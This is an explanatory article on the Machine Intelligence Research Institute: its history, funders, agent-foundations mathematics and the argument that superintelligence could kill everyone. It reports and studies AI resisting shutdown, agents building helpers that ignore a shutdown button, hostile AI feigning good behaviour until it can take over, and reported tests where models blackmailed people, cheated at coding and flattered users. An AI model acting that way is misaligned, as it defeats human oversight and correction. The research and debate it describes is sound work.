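# The Machine Intelligence Research Institute: from the Singularity Institute to extinction-risk advocacy

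## How the institute was founded, led and funded

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works to prevent artificial intelligence from causing human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a 20-year-old writer on AI, founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who provided its first funding. The institute originally aimed to speed up the arrival of superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including scientific, economic and military ones. It then spent most of its life working on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Since 2023 it has mainly campaigned for governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Very few people decided on these changes of direction, and only slightly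 more funded the institute.

### From hastening AI to making it safe

The "singularity" in the institute's original name is the point at which smarter-than-human minds take over the work of technological progress. MIRI says in its history that the founders wanted to accelerate progress towards such minds. Yudkowsky had published "The Plan to Singularity" seven months before the founding, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an outside chronology. In 2001 the institute launched Flare, a programming language intended to help build a superhuman AI, and dropped it two years later.

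Yudkowsky at first wanted superintelligence built as soon as possible because he thought any sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what is right and act on it. Between 2000 and 2003 he came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, however intelligent it was, and that rushing to build one was dangerous because it could pursue a goal incompatible with human survival. He used the term "Friendly AI" for the alternative, a superintelligence designed to be safe and good for humans.

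Accounts differ on when the institute turned to AI safety. MIRI dates the change to 2000–2003, while others put it in 2005, the year the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. The earlier date clearly fits Yudkowsky's own thinking better, since *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) already set out the design features that a benevolent AI would need. The institute itself changed more slowly, moving over most of a decade from trying to build AI safely to studying how anyone could. Until 2006, it described its purpose on tax returns as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". As late as 2008 it gave a grant to OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI. The wording on its tax returns shifted to developing the theory of safe AI only in 2010.

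### The Summits, LessWrong and Michael Vassar

In 2003 Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to attract the programmers with a book about rationality. Tyler Emerson became executive director in March 2004. Under Emerson the institute moved to California, started an annual conference called the Singularity Summit, and gained the support of the investor Peter Thiel, who matched $100,000 in donations in the winter of 2005–06. Thiel and his foundation remained important funders until 2015. The first Summit took place at Stanford in May 2006, and the conference ran every year until 2012, with talks on robotics, brain-computer interfaces and regenerative medicine as well as AI.

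The book turned into a long series of blog posts, now known as the Sequences, on human reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI. In February 2009 Yudkowsky used them to start LessWrong, a community blog. The institute described LessWrong that year as a key venue for recruitment, and many of its visiting fellows had first heard of it there. Timelines records that several of the institute's larger donors first encountered its ideas through a Harry Potter fan fiction that Yudkowsky began publishing in 2010.

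Michael Vassar, a longtime supporter with a business degree, introduced himself as the new president in MIRI's *Introducing Myself* (2009), posted that February. He promised more research, but judging by MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), a tribute by his successor and therefore a generous account, his main contributions were to nearly double the budget between 2009 and 2011, make the Summit valuable enough to sell, and turn mostly online discussion into local groups in New York and the Bay Area. The institute drew staff and supporters from these groups. Vassar also lost interest in OpenCog. Financial controls did not keep up with the institute's growth. In November 2009 an intern, Amy Willey, uncovered the theft of $118,803, about 22% of that year's budget of $541,080. Vassar left to start a medical company. According to the newsletter, he resigned more than a year before January 2013,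 so in late 2011 or the first days of 2012.

### Karnofsky's critique and Muehlhauser's reforms

Luke Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and was executive director by November. In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on LessWrong, the most thorough criticism the institute had yet received. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to assess the institute. Karnofsky declined to recommend it and wrote that withholding money from the institute would probably serve its mission better than donating.

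Some of his complaints were about competence. He found no impressive endorsements. Supporters liked to cite Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but both seemed to him to disagree with the institute's views. Staff and supporters appeared to believe they were more rational than other people, without outside successes to show for it, and they had set few goals by which anyone could measure them. He also thought a theft on that scale in so small an organisation pointed to a serious failure of hiring or controls.

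Karnofsky also objected to the institute's ideas. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute built an AI it believed to be Friendly, even if a hundred of the world's most capable people had checked the argument for its safety, because the plan relied entirely on a complicated theory with no experiment beforehand. He also thought the institute had neglected a safer design, "tool AI", such as Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driver to decide. In his scheme, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the data, but the tool reports the answer while the agent carries it out. Programmers can usually separate the two steps, so he expected general AI to arrive in tool form. He thought such a tool would help so much with safety research that it would make earlier theories of Friendliness pointless.

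Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, accepted most of the criticisms of how the institute was run. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he wrote that he had phoned the institute's advisers after his appointment, and that most of them told him nobody there had ever asked for their advice before. Yudkowsky admitted, "I didn't have the ability to run this organization, and knew this". Muehlhauser reported that the institute had won judgments against two former employees for the full sum stolen, but had so far recovered only several thousand dollars. He rejected the advice to withhold funds because he thought it would be easier to reform a group that already had staff and supporters than to start another.

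Yudkowsky replied to the argument about tools that "just make suggestions" sounds safe in English, but somebody still has to turn it into mathematics. A tool might recommend a DNA sequence and predict that the resulting protein will cure cancer, but no human can verify this by inspection. If the programmers then make the tool favour plans that people understand and approve of, it will choose its output for its effect on readers, and it may do best by misleading them. Either design therefore needs specialists who can spot such problems in the mathematics, and the institute existed to employ them. He added that plenty of software, from car controllers to trading programs, acts without human approval because getting it is slow and expensive.

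Karnofsky later gave up much of his position. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, written in 2016, he explained that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward, might make effective agents easier to build than effective tools. He had also taken the silence of AI experts as a sign that they had strong counterarguments. After meeting more of them and seeing the reception of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he concluded that most had not engaged with the question. His objection to untested theory has held up better. MIRI's own current view, that the alignment problem is not on track to be solved in time, is fairly close to his original position.

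He also credited MIRI with better management. In 2012, under Muehlhauser, the institute built its first comprehensive donor database, began tracking the costs and expected benefits of major projects, and moved its rationality training into a separate charity, the Center for Applied Rationality. By MIRI's count, it also produced more peer-reviewed publications than in all earlier years combined, although some were delayed until 2013.

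In December 2012 Singularity University, a separate organisation, bought the Summit conference from the Singularity Institute. According to the institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the institute also agreed to change its name so that the public would not confuse the two organisations. The name itself was not sold, though people sometimes describe the deal that way. Most of the proceeds went into a fund for Friendly AI researchers. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on 30 January 2013. Muehlhauser presented the sale as the end of twelve years spent largely on building a movement, and in April 2013 he announced that MIRI would do less outreach and concentrate on mathematics.

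### Soares, Bourgon and the chairman

In *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director*, Muehlhauser (2015) announced that he was leaving for a research post at GiveWell. Nate Soares succeeded him on 1 June 2015 with the board's unanimous support (Muehlhauser, 2015, *June 2015 Newsletter*). Soares was working at Google when he attended his first MIRI workshop in December 2013, and he joined the staff a few months later. In *I am Nate Soares, AMA*, he said he expected to think more about global coordination and interested academics as director, and less about particular mathematical problems.

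During his tenure, the institute undertook its largest research effort and lost confidence in it. In 2018 MIRI began keeping most new research private by default. By 2020 its leaders doubted that their existing lines of work would produce results in time. Spending peaked that year at $7.7 million, when the team was largest, and fell to $5.4 million in 2022.

Malo Bourgon, chief operating officer since 2016, then took over as chief executive. MIRI tried out the arrangement from February 2023 and made it official in June. The public heard of it only in October, as Bourgon recalls in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), and many accounts date his appointment to that month. Soares, who wrote that morale had been low in recent years, became president. He described the change as largely a recognition of the status quo, since Bourgon had long run the institute day to day. Still, it put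 a manager in charge just as MIRI turned from research to public advocacy.

Yudkowsky became chair of the board at the same time. MIRI said this was to reflect "the de facto reality that his views get a large weight" in its strategy. That fairly describes its whole history. He said he could not run the organisation, and others ran it for most of its existence, but its purpose has tended to change when he changed his mind. The board allowed for some disagreement on research by giving Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon separate budgets, because they favoured different technical directions.

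### Who paid

Karnofsky later led Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell and became one of MIRI's main funders. It made its first grant in 2016, with "strong reservations" about the technical research, and a much larger one in 2017, after an outside expert praised one of MIRI's papers. The figures up to 2021 in this table come from Timelines, and the later ones from MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

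| Date | Funder | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $500,000 | |
| October 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $3.75 million | over three years |
| February 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $2.11 million | over two years |
| February 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $7.70 million | over two years; includes $1.46 million from Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX |
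| May 2021 | Anonymous | $15.59 million in the cryptocurrency MKR | at most $2.5 million a year until 2024; the rest available in 2025 |
| May 2021 | Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum | $4.38 million in ether | |
| December 2025 | About 350 donors, plus a matching grant | $3.40 million | $1.6 million of it from the Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Early 2026 | Anonymous | $2.9 million | |
| Early 2026 | Dustin Moskovitz, co-founder of Facebook | $10 million | |

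The two gifts of May 2021 totaled about $20 million, more than Open Philanthropy's four grants combined. Both were in cryptocurrency, whose price had already affected the institute's income. MIRI's 2017 fundraiser brought in $2.5 million, nearly a third of it from Buterin, but the 2019 one raised about $600,000. MIRI attributed the fall partly to lower cryptocurrency prices, its reliance on a few big donors and its policy of secrecy, which had left donors with little research to judge.

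After the gifts of 2020 and 2021, MIRI held no fundraiser until December 2025. MIRI (2025) explained that by then it was spending about $7.1 million a year and expected to end the year with $10 million in reserve. It wanted two years' costs in reserve, or $16 million, so it asked for $6 million. It raised 57% of that, which was still more than any previous MIRI fundraiser had raised, and 195 of the roughly 350 donors were new.

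Dependence on a few large donors has given MIRI unusual freedom. In the six years without a fundraiser, its leaders kept research private, lost confidence in much of it and then changed the institute's purpose. They did not have to defend each decision to supporters as they went along, as a charity living on small donations would have. MIRI also went without the kind of outside test that Karnofsky had wanted in 2012. When it asked the public for donations again, it admitted that it did not know how many past funders would support its new work on communications and governance.

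Individual donors gave an encouraging but small $1.8 million, about a quarter of a year's spending. While the fundraiser ran, MIRI could not say whether it would hire one or two people for its communications team or many more, and it expected to spend much of 2026 raising money. Two donors ended this uncertainty within weeks, and MIRI's reserves roughly tripled. Moskovitz's $10 million alone exceeds the $8 million that MIRI had expected to spend in 2026. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, also fund Good Ventures, the foundation that usually pays for Open Philanthropy's grants, so more than $22 million of the money in the table probably came from the couple.

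## The mathematics of agents: what MIRI tried to solve and what it found

From 2013 MIRI's main research was agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about should form beliefs, make decisions and accept correction. MIRI wanted to know what a real superintelligence would have to approximate before anyone built one, though nobody there expected to build the ideal reasoner itself. The work produced one substantial theorem about reasoning and several clearly stated problems, but no method for making an AI system safe. MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team in 2024.

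### Why theory had to come first

MIRI argued for this order of work in its technical agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). Soares and Fallenstein thought testing could not establish that a system smarter than its makers was safe, because the system might find strategies nobody had thought to test. Their example was a genetic algorithm that two researchers had used to design an oscillator. It turned the tracks on a circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have revealed this solution.

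Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted a precise statement of the problem an AI system should solve, and an explanation of why a given system would solve it. The explanation had to wait until such systems existed, but work on the statement could begin at once. They compared the task to computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible continuations and works backwards from the end. No computer can build the whole tree, but programmers can understand their shortcuts as approximations to it. MIRI hoped to describe a similar ideal for general intelligence.

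In the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein favoured problems that few others were studying and that nobody could safely hand over to an AI. A system with reasons to deceive its programmers, for instance, is a poor choice for research on preventing deception. They conceded that practice has often come before theory, but argued that safety-critical work could not wait for theory to catch up. They also conceded that their results might help people build capable AI of any kind. The plan needed time, and in 2014 they thought superintelligence was probably decades away.

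### Löb's theorem, self-trust and cooperation

An AI that improves itself has to decide whether to trust a smarter successor. It cannot predict everything the successor will do, because then the successor would not be smarter, so it has to rely on a general argument, such as "my successor acts only on what it can prove, and what it proves is true".

Formal logic poses a problem for the second half of this argument. Löb's theorem, published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955, concerns any formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic. If the system proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true" for some sentence φ, it also proves φ. A system that proved this for every sentence would therefore prove that 0 = 1. So a consistent system cannot prove that everything it proves is true, and it cannot prove this about a successor that uses the same logic. It can prove it about a weaker successor, but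 then each generation has to reason with less powerful logic than its parent. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* uses "tiling" for an agent's repeated creation of similar or better versions of itself, and "Löbian obstacle" for its inability to prove that their proofs can be trusted.

One remedy, suggested by a reviewer, is to give the original agent enough extra axioms to trust a long but finite line of successors. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) agreed that this helped "in a sense", but he was more interested in what the obstacle revealed about gaps in the theory of reasoning. MIRI found partial solutions in simplified models, but no general one.

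Löb's theorem also led to a more encouraging result. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) considered programs that play the game once, after reading each other's source code. Researchers in the 1980s had already designed a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. It cannot be exploited, but two versions written in different notation defect against each other. Simulating the opponent does not solve the problem, because two programs that did this would simulate each other forever.

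LaVictoire and colleagues instead studied FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If arithmetic proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot. Two FairBots will cooperate with each other, although mutual defection also looks possible. To prove this, let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates".

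1. By the design of the programs, □A → B and □B → A.
2. Suppose there is a proof of "A and B". Then there is a proof of A and a proof of B.
3. By step 1, both programs then cooperate. Arithmetic can therefore prove □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves "A and B".

Each program finds the proof and cooperates. No similar argument leads to defection, because FairBot looks for proofs of cooperation and defects only when it finds none. Vladimir Slepnev proved the result first, in an unpublished draft.

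FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, even though defecting would earn it a higher payoff. LaVictoire and colleagues corrected this with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. They defended taking advantage of CooperateBot by comparing it to a cold virus, which "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, though nobody feels obliged to spread it in return.

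In a longer version, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues showed that no program is best against all opponents, because an opponent can always reward or punish some arbitrary feature of a program, such as a willingness to cooperate with defectors. They also asked whether their theorems meant that intelligent, rational agents would cooperate in practice, and answered, "In a word, no, not yet." The programs need a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and may need impossibly long computations. Later work extended the argument to programs with limited memory and time, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) still uses the FairBot proof as an example of stable cooperation.

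### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory describes uncertainty about the world, but not about the result of a calculation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. The laws of probability then require a perfect reasoner to be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. But someone who has not done the calculation should assign it a probability of about 10%.

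MIRI already had one method that respected logical relations between claims and another that learned statistical patterns such as the frequency of digits. Soares recalled that simple versions of the two methods seemed incompatible, and that attempts to combine them led to logical induction.

Logical induction treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 50% means the reasoner will buy or sell a share for 50 cents. Traders can buy and sell every day while a slow process of deduction proves more and more theorems. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader can make unbounded profits from these prices while risking only a bounded loss. "Efficient" means a computer can work out the trading strategy in polynomial time, so the work does not grow exponentially as the days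 pass.

Suppose a reasoner is certain that a program will output 0 and equally certain that it will output 1. A trader can sell one share in each claim for a total of $2 and will owe at most $1, since only one can be true. By repeating the trade, the trader makes unlimited money without risk, so the reasoner violates the criterion before anyone runs the program. Similarly, if the reasoner kept pricing "this digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents, a trader could profit by selling shares in digit after digit. The price has to settle near 10 cents unless there is an efficient way to predict the digits.

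Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable algorithm can meet the criterion. Roughly, it simulates a growing collection of traders, limits their losses, and sets prices at which their combined trades gain almost nothing. Its beliefs become logically consistent in the limit, and it learns many patterns before it can prove them. It also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones while avoiding the paradoxes of self-reference. This gives a partial, probabilistic answer to the problem of self-trust.

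"Logical Induction" describes its algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and has no way to choose which questions to spend them on. Most of its good properties hold only in the limit, or with such weak guarantees on speed that it could be badly wrong for any practical length of time. When a reviewer of an earlier paper complained about exponential running times, Soares replied that existing ideals of induction could not be computed at all. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, and logical induction is the programme's best result, but it has not yet given AI developers something to approximate, as Shannon's tree did for chess programmers.

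### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

Most goals are easier to achieve if nobody switches you off. An AI that pursues a goal efficiently therefore has a reason to resist its makers when they try to correct it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called a system corrigible if it cooperates with such corrections anyway. They studied a small version of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button, and wanted a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) that would make the agent:

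- shut down when someone presses the button;
- not try to prevent the press;
- not try to cause the press;
- make sure that any machines it builds also obey the button;
- otherwise pursue its normal goal.

Let N be the score for the normal goal and S the score for shutting down. If the agent simply switches from N to S when someone presses the button, it will usually care which happens. It will guard the button if it expects a higher score from N, and press the button itself if it expects a higher score from S. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, proposed "utility indifference", which adds a payment to cancel the difference. The agent takes an action a, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and acts again. Its utility is

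- N, if nobody presses the button;
- S + f(a), if somebody does,

where f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a], and E means the expected value.

For example, if the agent expects 100 from its normal goal and 10 from shutting down, the compensating term is 90. The agent then expects 100 whether or not the button is pressed, so it gains nothing merely by changing the chance of a press. After a press, the term is constant, so the agent does best by shutting down.

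The proposal fails the requirement about other machines. If p is the probability of a press, the expected utility of the agent's first action is

(1 − p) × E[N | no press, a] + p × (E[S | press, a] + f(a)) = E[N | no press, a].

Both p and S have dropped out, so the agent chooses its first action as if the button will never matter. Suppose it can build a helper that obeys the button, which gives an expected score of 100, or one that ignores the button and takes slightly fewer resources to build, which gives 101. It will build the second. For the same reason, it has no incentive to maintain the wiring of its own button. It can also gain by arranging for people to press the button whenever something goes wrong, since only the cases without a press count towards its score.

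In an email that Soares published, Yudkowsky said that Armstrong's original proposal "completely failed to work" but was still progress, because it replaced jokes about off switches with a definite open problem. Later researchers have proposed other designs. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* stresses that the difficulties follow directly from maximising expected utility. They apply less clearly to today's AI systems, whose makers train them on data instead of writing down a utility function.

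### Functional decision theory

MIRI also wanted to know what an ideal agent should do when others can predict its choice. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A predictor who is right 99% of the time offers you two boxes. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is opaque and contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected you to take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes.

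Taking only the opaque box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average. Taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Causal decision theory still recommends taking both, because your choice cannot change what is in the boxes, and taking the second box adds $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, because that choice is good evidence that the million is there. But it also recommends avoiding a harmless habit if a gene causes both the habit and a disease.

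*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. The predictor has in effect computed the same function, so if the function outputs "one box", the million is there. The theory permits the habit because avoiding it would not change the gene. The theory also does better than both rivals in Parfit's hitchhiker, where a driver rescues you from the desert only if he predicts that you will pay him once you reach town. Followers of the other two theories would refuse to pay once they were safe, so the driver leaves them behind. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) also reported good results for the theory in classical games.

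In 2019 the philosopher William MacAskill published a counterexample to functional decision theory. You must choose between two boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will kill you, and the right one is empty but costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she expected you to choose the right box, and she left a note telling you so. Functional decision theory tells you to take the left box. MacAskill thought this was plainly wrong, since you know the bomb is there and can save your life for $100.

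Defenders reply that one should judge the whole policy. Someone who always takes the left box almost never finds a bomb in it, and in every other case saves the $100 that the right box costs. On these odds, always taking the left box is better unless you would pay more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars to avoid dying. The reply is consistent, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks a decision theory should advise the person actually looking at the bomb.

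A more serious difficulty for an AI designer is that nobody has defined the theory completely. It requires the agent to work out what would follow if its function gave an output that it does not give. Soares and Fallenstein had already asked what counts as the same function, such as whether a program in another language counts, or one that agrees only 98% of the time, and *Functional Decision Theory* did not settle the question.

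### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy found MIRI's research so hard to judge that it organised a review before making its first grant. MIRI chose five recent results for review. The four technical advisers included Paul Christiano, a co-author of the FairBot paper, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Eight outside academics reviewed the papers, and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours studying the agenda.

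Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research. It compared MIRI's total output to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years, but made an exception for a technically impressive paper on reasoning about proofs in verification software. The advisers agreed strongly that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. They were less sure of their verdict on the agenda's relevance. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

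Soares accepted many of the detailed criticisms. He agreed that advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on formal logic, and that its makers probably would not understand its reasoning in a principled way. He disagreed about how dangerous this would be, and he thought basic research could still change which kind of AI arrived first. Yudkowsky added that the work was valuable mainly for stating problems clearly, and that a usable solution would probably look simple once found. Dewey, in a later assessment, *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, summarised MIRI's case as the belief that people who lack a theory of good reasoning will make many mistakes, and that even small mistakes in an advanced AI are likely to be catastrophic. MIRI's staff called this a decent summary.

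The reviewers had not seen the finished version of logical induction. A machine-learning researcher later praised it highly, which helped persuade Open Philanthropy to give MIRI a larger grant in 2017. The reviewers' doubts about relevance have nevertheless held up well, because deep learning produced the leading AI systems and agent foundations did not change the field's direction.

### Private research and the end of the team

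MIRI had already tried to move closer to machine learning. In *New paper* (2016), it announced that it would spend about half of its research time on a second agenda, which aimed to align advanced versions of existing learning systems. Several of the researchers working on this agenda soon left, and MIRI largely dropped it.

In 2017 MIRI began a different and more ambitious programme that relied heavily on software engineering. In November 2018 Soares publicly described it, in general terms, as a search for new foundations for AI, an alternative to deep learning that people could understand and align from the start. He also explained why MIRI kept new results private by default. He said some results might help others build more capable AI, and researchers would think more freely if they did not have to consider whether each idea was safe to share or spend time explaining it to outsiders.

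In December 2020 MIRI reported that the programme had made limited progress and that its research leaders were looking for more promising approaches. The programme never produced the alternative it was meant to find. MIRI kept most of the details private, which may have stopped dangerous ideas from spreading but also prevented others from learning from the failure. Outsiders cannot tell whether the idea was unworkable, the team was too small or the time was too short.

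MIRI continued to work on agent foundations alongside this programme, and published more of it. Scott Garrabrant, the lead author of *Logical Induction*, developed a new mathematical approach to inferring causes from data. MIRI later made policy and public communication its priorities. It then parted ways with the agent foundations team in mid-2024, and the researchers continued their work independently.

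People still work on some of the old problems. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Abram Demski, a former member of the team, advertised for help with tiling agents. One reader questioned whether the Löbian obstacle was worth the extra difficulty, and suggested assuming that the top level of the learning algorithm stays fixed while the system it trains becomes more powerful. MIRI's own technical work is now mostly the Technical Governance Team's research on how governments could monitor and enforce a halt.

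## The argument that superintelligence would kill everyone, and its critics

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes him as calling survival "unattainable", because humanity would neither solve alignment nor try very hard to. The date made the post look like a joke, but a commenter later explained, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's approval, that only the title and one of the answers were jokes. Yudkowsky had already said much the same in November 2021.

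He advised people to work on raising the log odds of survival. On that scale, going from a 0.1% chance to 0.2% counts about as much as going from 33% to 50%, because both roughly double the odds. Work can therefore be worth doing even if it will almost certainly fail. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, one reader accepted this goal for the sake of argument but found the talk of dying demotivating.

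In June 2022 Yudkowsky gave his reasons in "AGI Ruin", a list of more than forty points that MIRI also hosts on its website. He set a low standard for success, saying he would accept a powerful AI that carried out one decisive engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought the problem was solvable in principle, and wrote that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Without the textbook, they would have to find the right ideas before their first serious failure.

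At that time he saw little hope in restraint. He expected five other developers to be able to destroy the world two years after the leading one could. He thought an agreement among the largest developers would only delay this, unless progress in computer hardware and software stopped completely across the whole Earth. Without such a stop, somebody would have to use an aligned AI to prevent everyone else from building a dangerous one. His deliberately exaggerated example was an AI that destroyed all the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI models. He thought any AI able to do something so drastic would itself be dangerous. MIRI now campaigns for something close to the worldwide stop he described.

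### The argument in five steps

MIRI published a more orderly version for newcomers in early 2025, *The Problem* (Bensinger, Howe and colleagues, 2025). Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, followed that September. Both make roughly this argument:

1. AI abilities will not stop at the human level.
2. An AI that can complete long and difficult tasks will pursue goals persistently.
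3. Current training methods give developers no precise control over which goals it pursues.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would have reason to kill everyone, and would be able to.
5. Nobody could correct the first such failure, so alignment has to work the first time it matters.

The conclusion applies to a superintelligence built with something like today's methods and knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares do not think existing systems could kill everyone, and they make few predictions about when a superintelligence will arrive.

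### Abilities beyond the human level

Bensinger and colleagues point out that AI has tended to spend little time at the level of the best humans. Within a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. AI also has hardware advantages. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and adding computers is easier than enlarging the human brain, whose size is limited by the birth canal. AI can also speed up AI research, including research on improving itself.

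Critics mostly grant that superintelligence is possible. The physicist Shahin Kaveh writes in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* that he always assumed it was (Kaveh, 2026). Critics disagree more about whether progress will be sudden. Kraus thinks the argument may depend on a jump like the one from chimpanzee to human intelligence, which is far from certain.

### Why a capable AI would have goals

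MIRI's usual example of a machine with a goal is Stockfish, the leading chess program, which keeps trying to win and changes its tactics whenever an opponent gets in the way. Yudkowsky and Soares say that such a program "wants" to win, meaning only that it keeps steering towards that result, whether or not it feels anything. They expect the same of any AI that can manage a long project, because something always goes wrong and an AI that gave up would not finish. Companies that train AI to succeed are therefore also training it to persist.

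Almost any goal then gives an AI a reason to gather resources and resist correction. MIRI's work on corrigibility tried to solve the problem of resistance to correction, but failed.

Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, countered that millions of people use AI every day, often with new tools and in situations its training did not cover, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill anyone. Bensinger and colleagues had a partial answer to this. They argued that early chatbots seemed to have no goals but were also bad at long projects, and that both would change together. They noted that OpenAI's o1 model planned further ahead than earlier models and pursued its tasks more tenaciously.

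They also argued that an AI with no chance of taking over is in a different position from one with a real chance. A hostile AI could behave well until it had that chance. This is possible, but it means that good behaviour provides very little evidence about whether an AI is hostile, which was a large part of Mechanize's objection.

### What training produces

A training program produces a modern AI by repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the system's outputs score well. Engineers do not write the system's behaviour line by line, and nobody can tell what it will do by reading the weights. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such systems as "grown, not crafted".

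They compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured only passing on genes, but it did not produce people who care only about that. People like sugar and fat because those tastes once led to good nutrition. Now that people can make ice cream, the same tastes can harm them. Similarly, training an AI to be helpful might give it some other goal that coincides with being helpful only during training. A more powerful AI could satisfy that goal in ways its makers never imagined and would not want.

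Mechanize thought this comparison was badly flawed. Evolution can change only the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain and nothing that a person learns in life. AI training adjusts every weight directly, which makes it more like the learning inside a brain. A child who grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to think so too. Kraus added that no engineer supervised evolution, paused it to run tests or changed course when something looked wrong.

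Bensinger and colleagues had conceded that training is much less random than natural selection, but they thought the two still shared the important feature of finding simple solutions that work well enough and then building on them. Mechanize's objection weakens this comparison, which the book relies on heavily. But a child already has human instincts when it is taught, and an AI may not, so the example of the child is not conclusive either.

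Yudkowsky and Soares also offered more direct evidence in an online supplement. Models had blackmailed people in tests, cheated at coding, and flattered users or encouraged their delusions, and the chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". They took this as evidence that AI systems have alien drives. Mechanize replied that all of this behaviour is recognisably human, and that the theory could not be disproved because its defenders counted bad behaviour as evidence for it and dismissed good behaviour as possibly faked.

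This is a strong criticism of the word "alien" and of the argument's use of evidence. It is weaker against the claim that developers lack precise control, since the companies did not intend this behaviour, whether or not it is humanlike. Even so, inferring from occasional bad behaviour that an AI would have goals that lead it to kill everyone requires a theory, and that theory has made few predictions that could have been checked in advance.

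Kraus thought the best reason for optimism was that AI could help with alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares replied that an AI able to solve the problem by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people cannot tell good solutions from bad ones. MIRI's failure to find a solution may help explain this pessimism, but it is weak evidence about what much larger groups could do with better tools. Near-future AI could contribute ideas and experiments that people can check, which would be useful even if it could not solve the whole problem.

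### Why the wrong goals would be fatal

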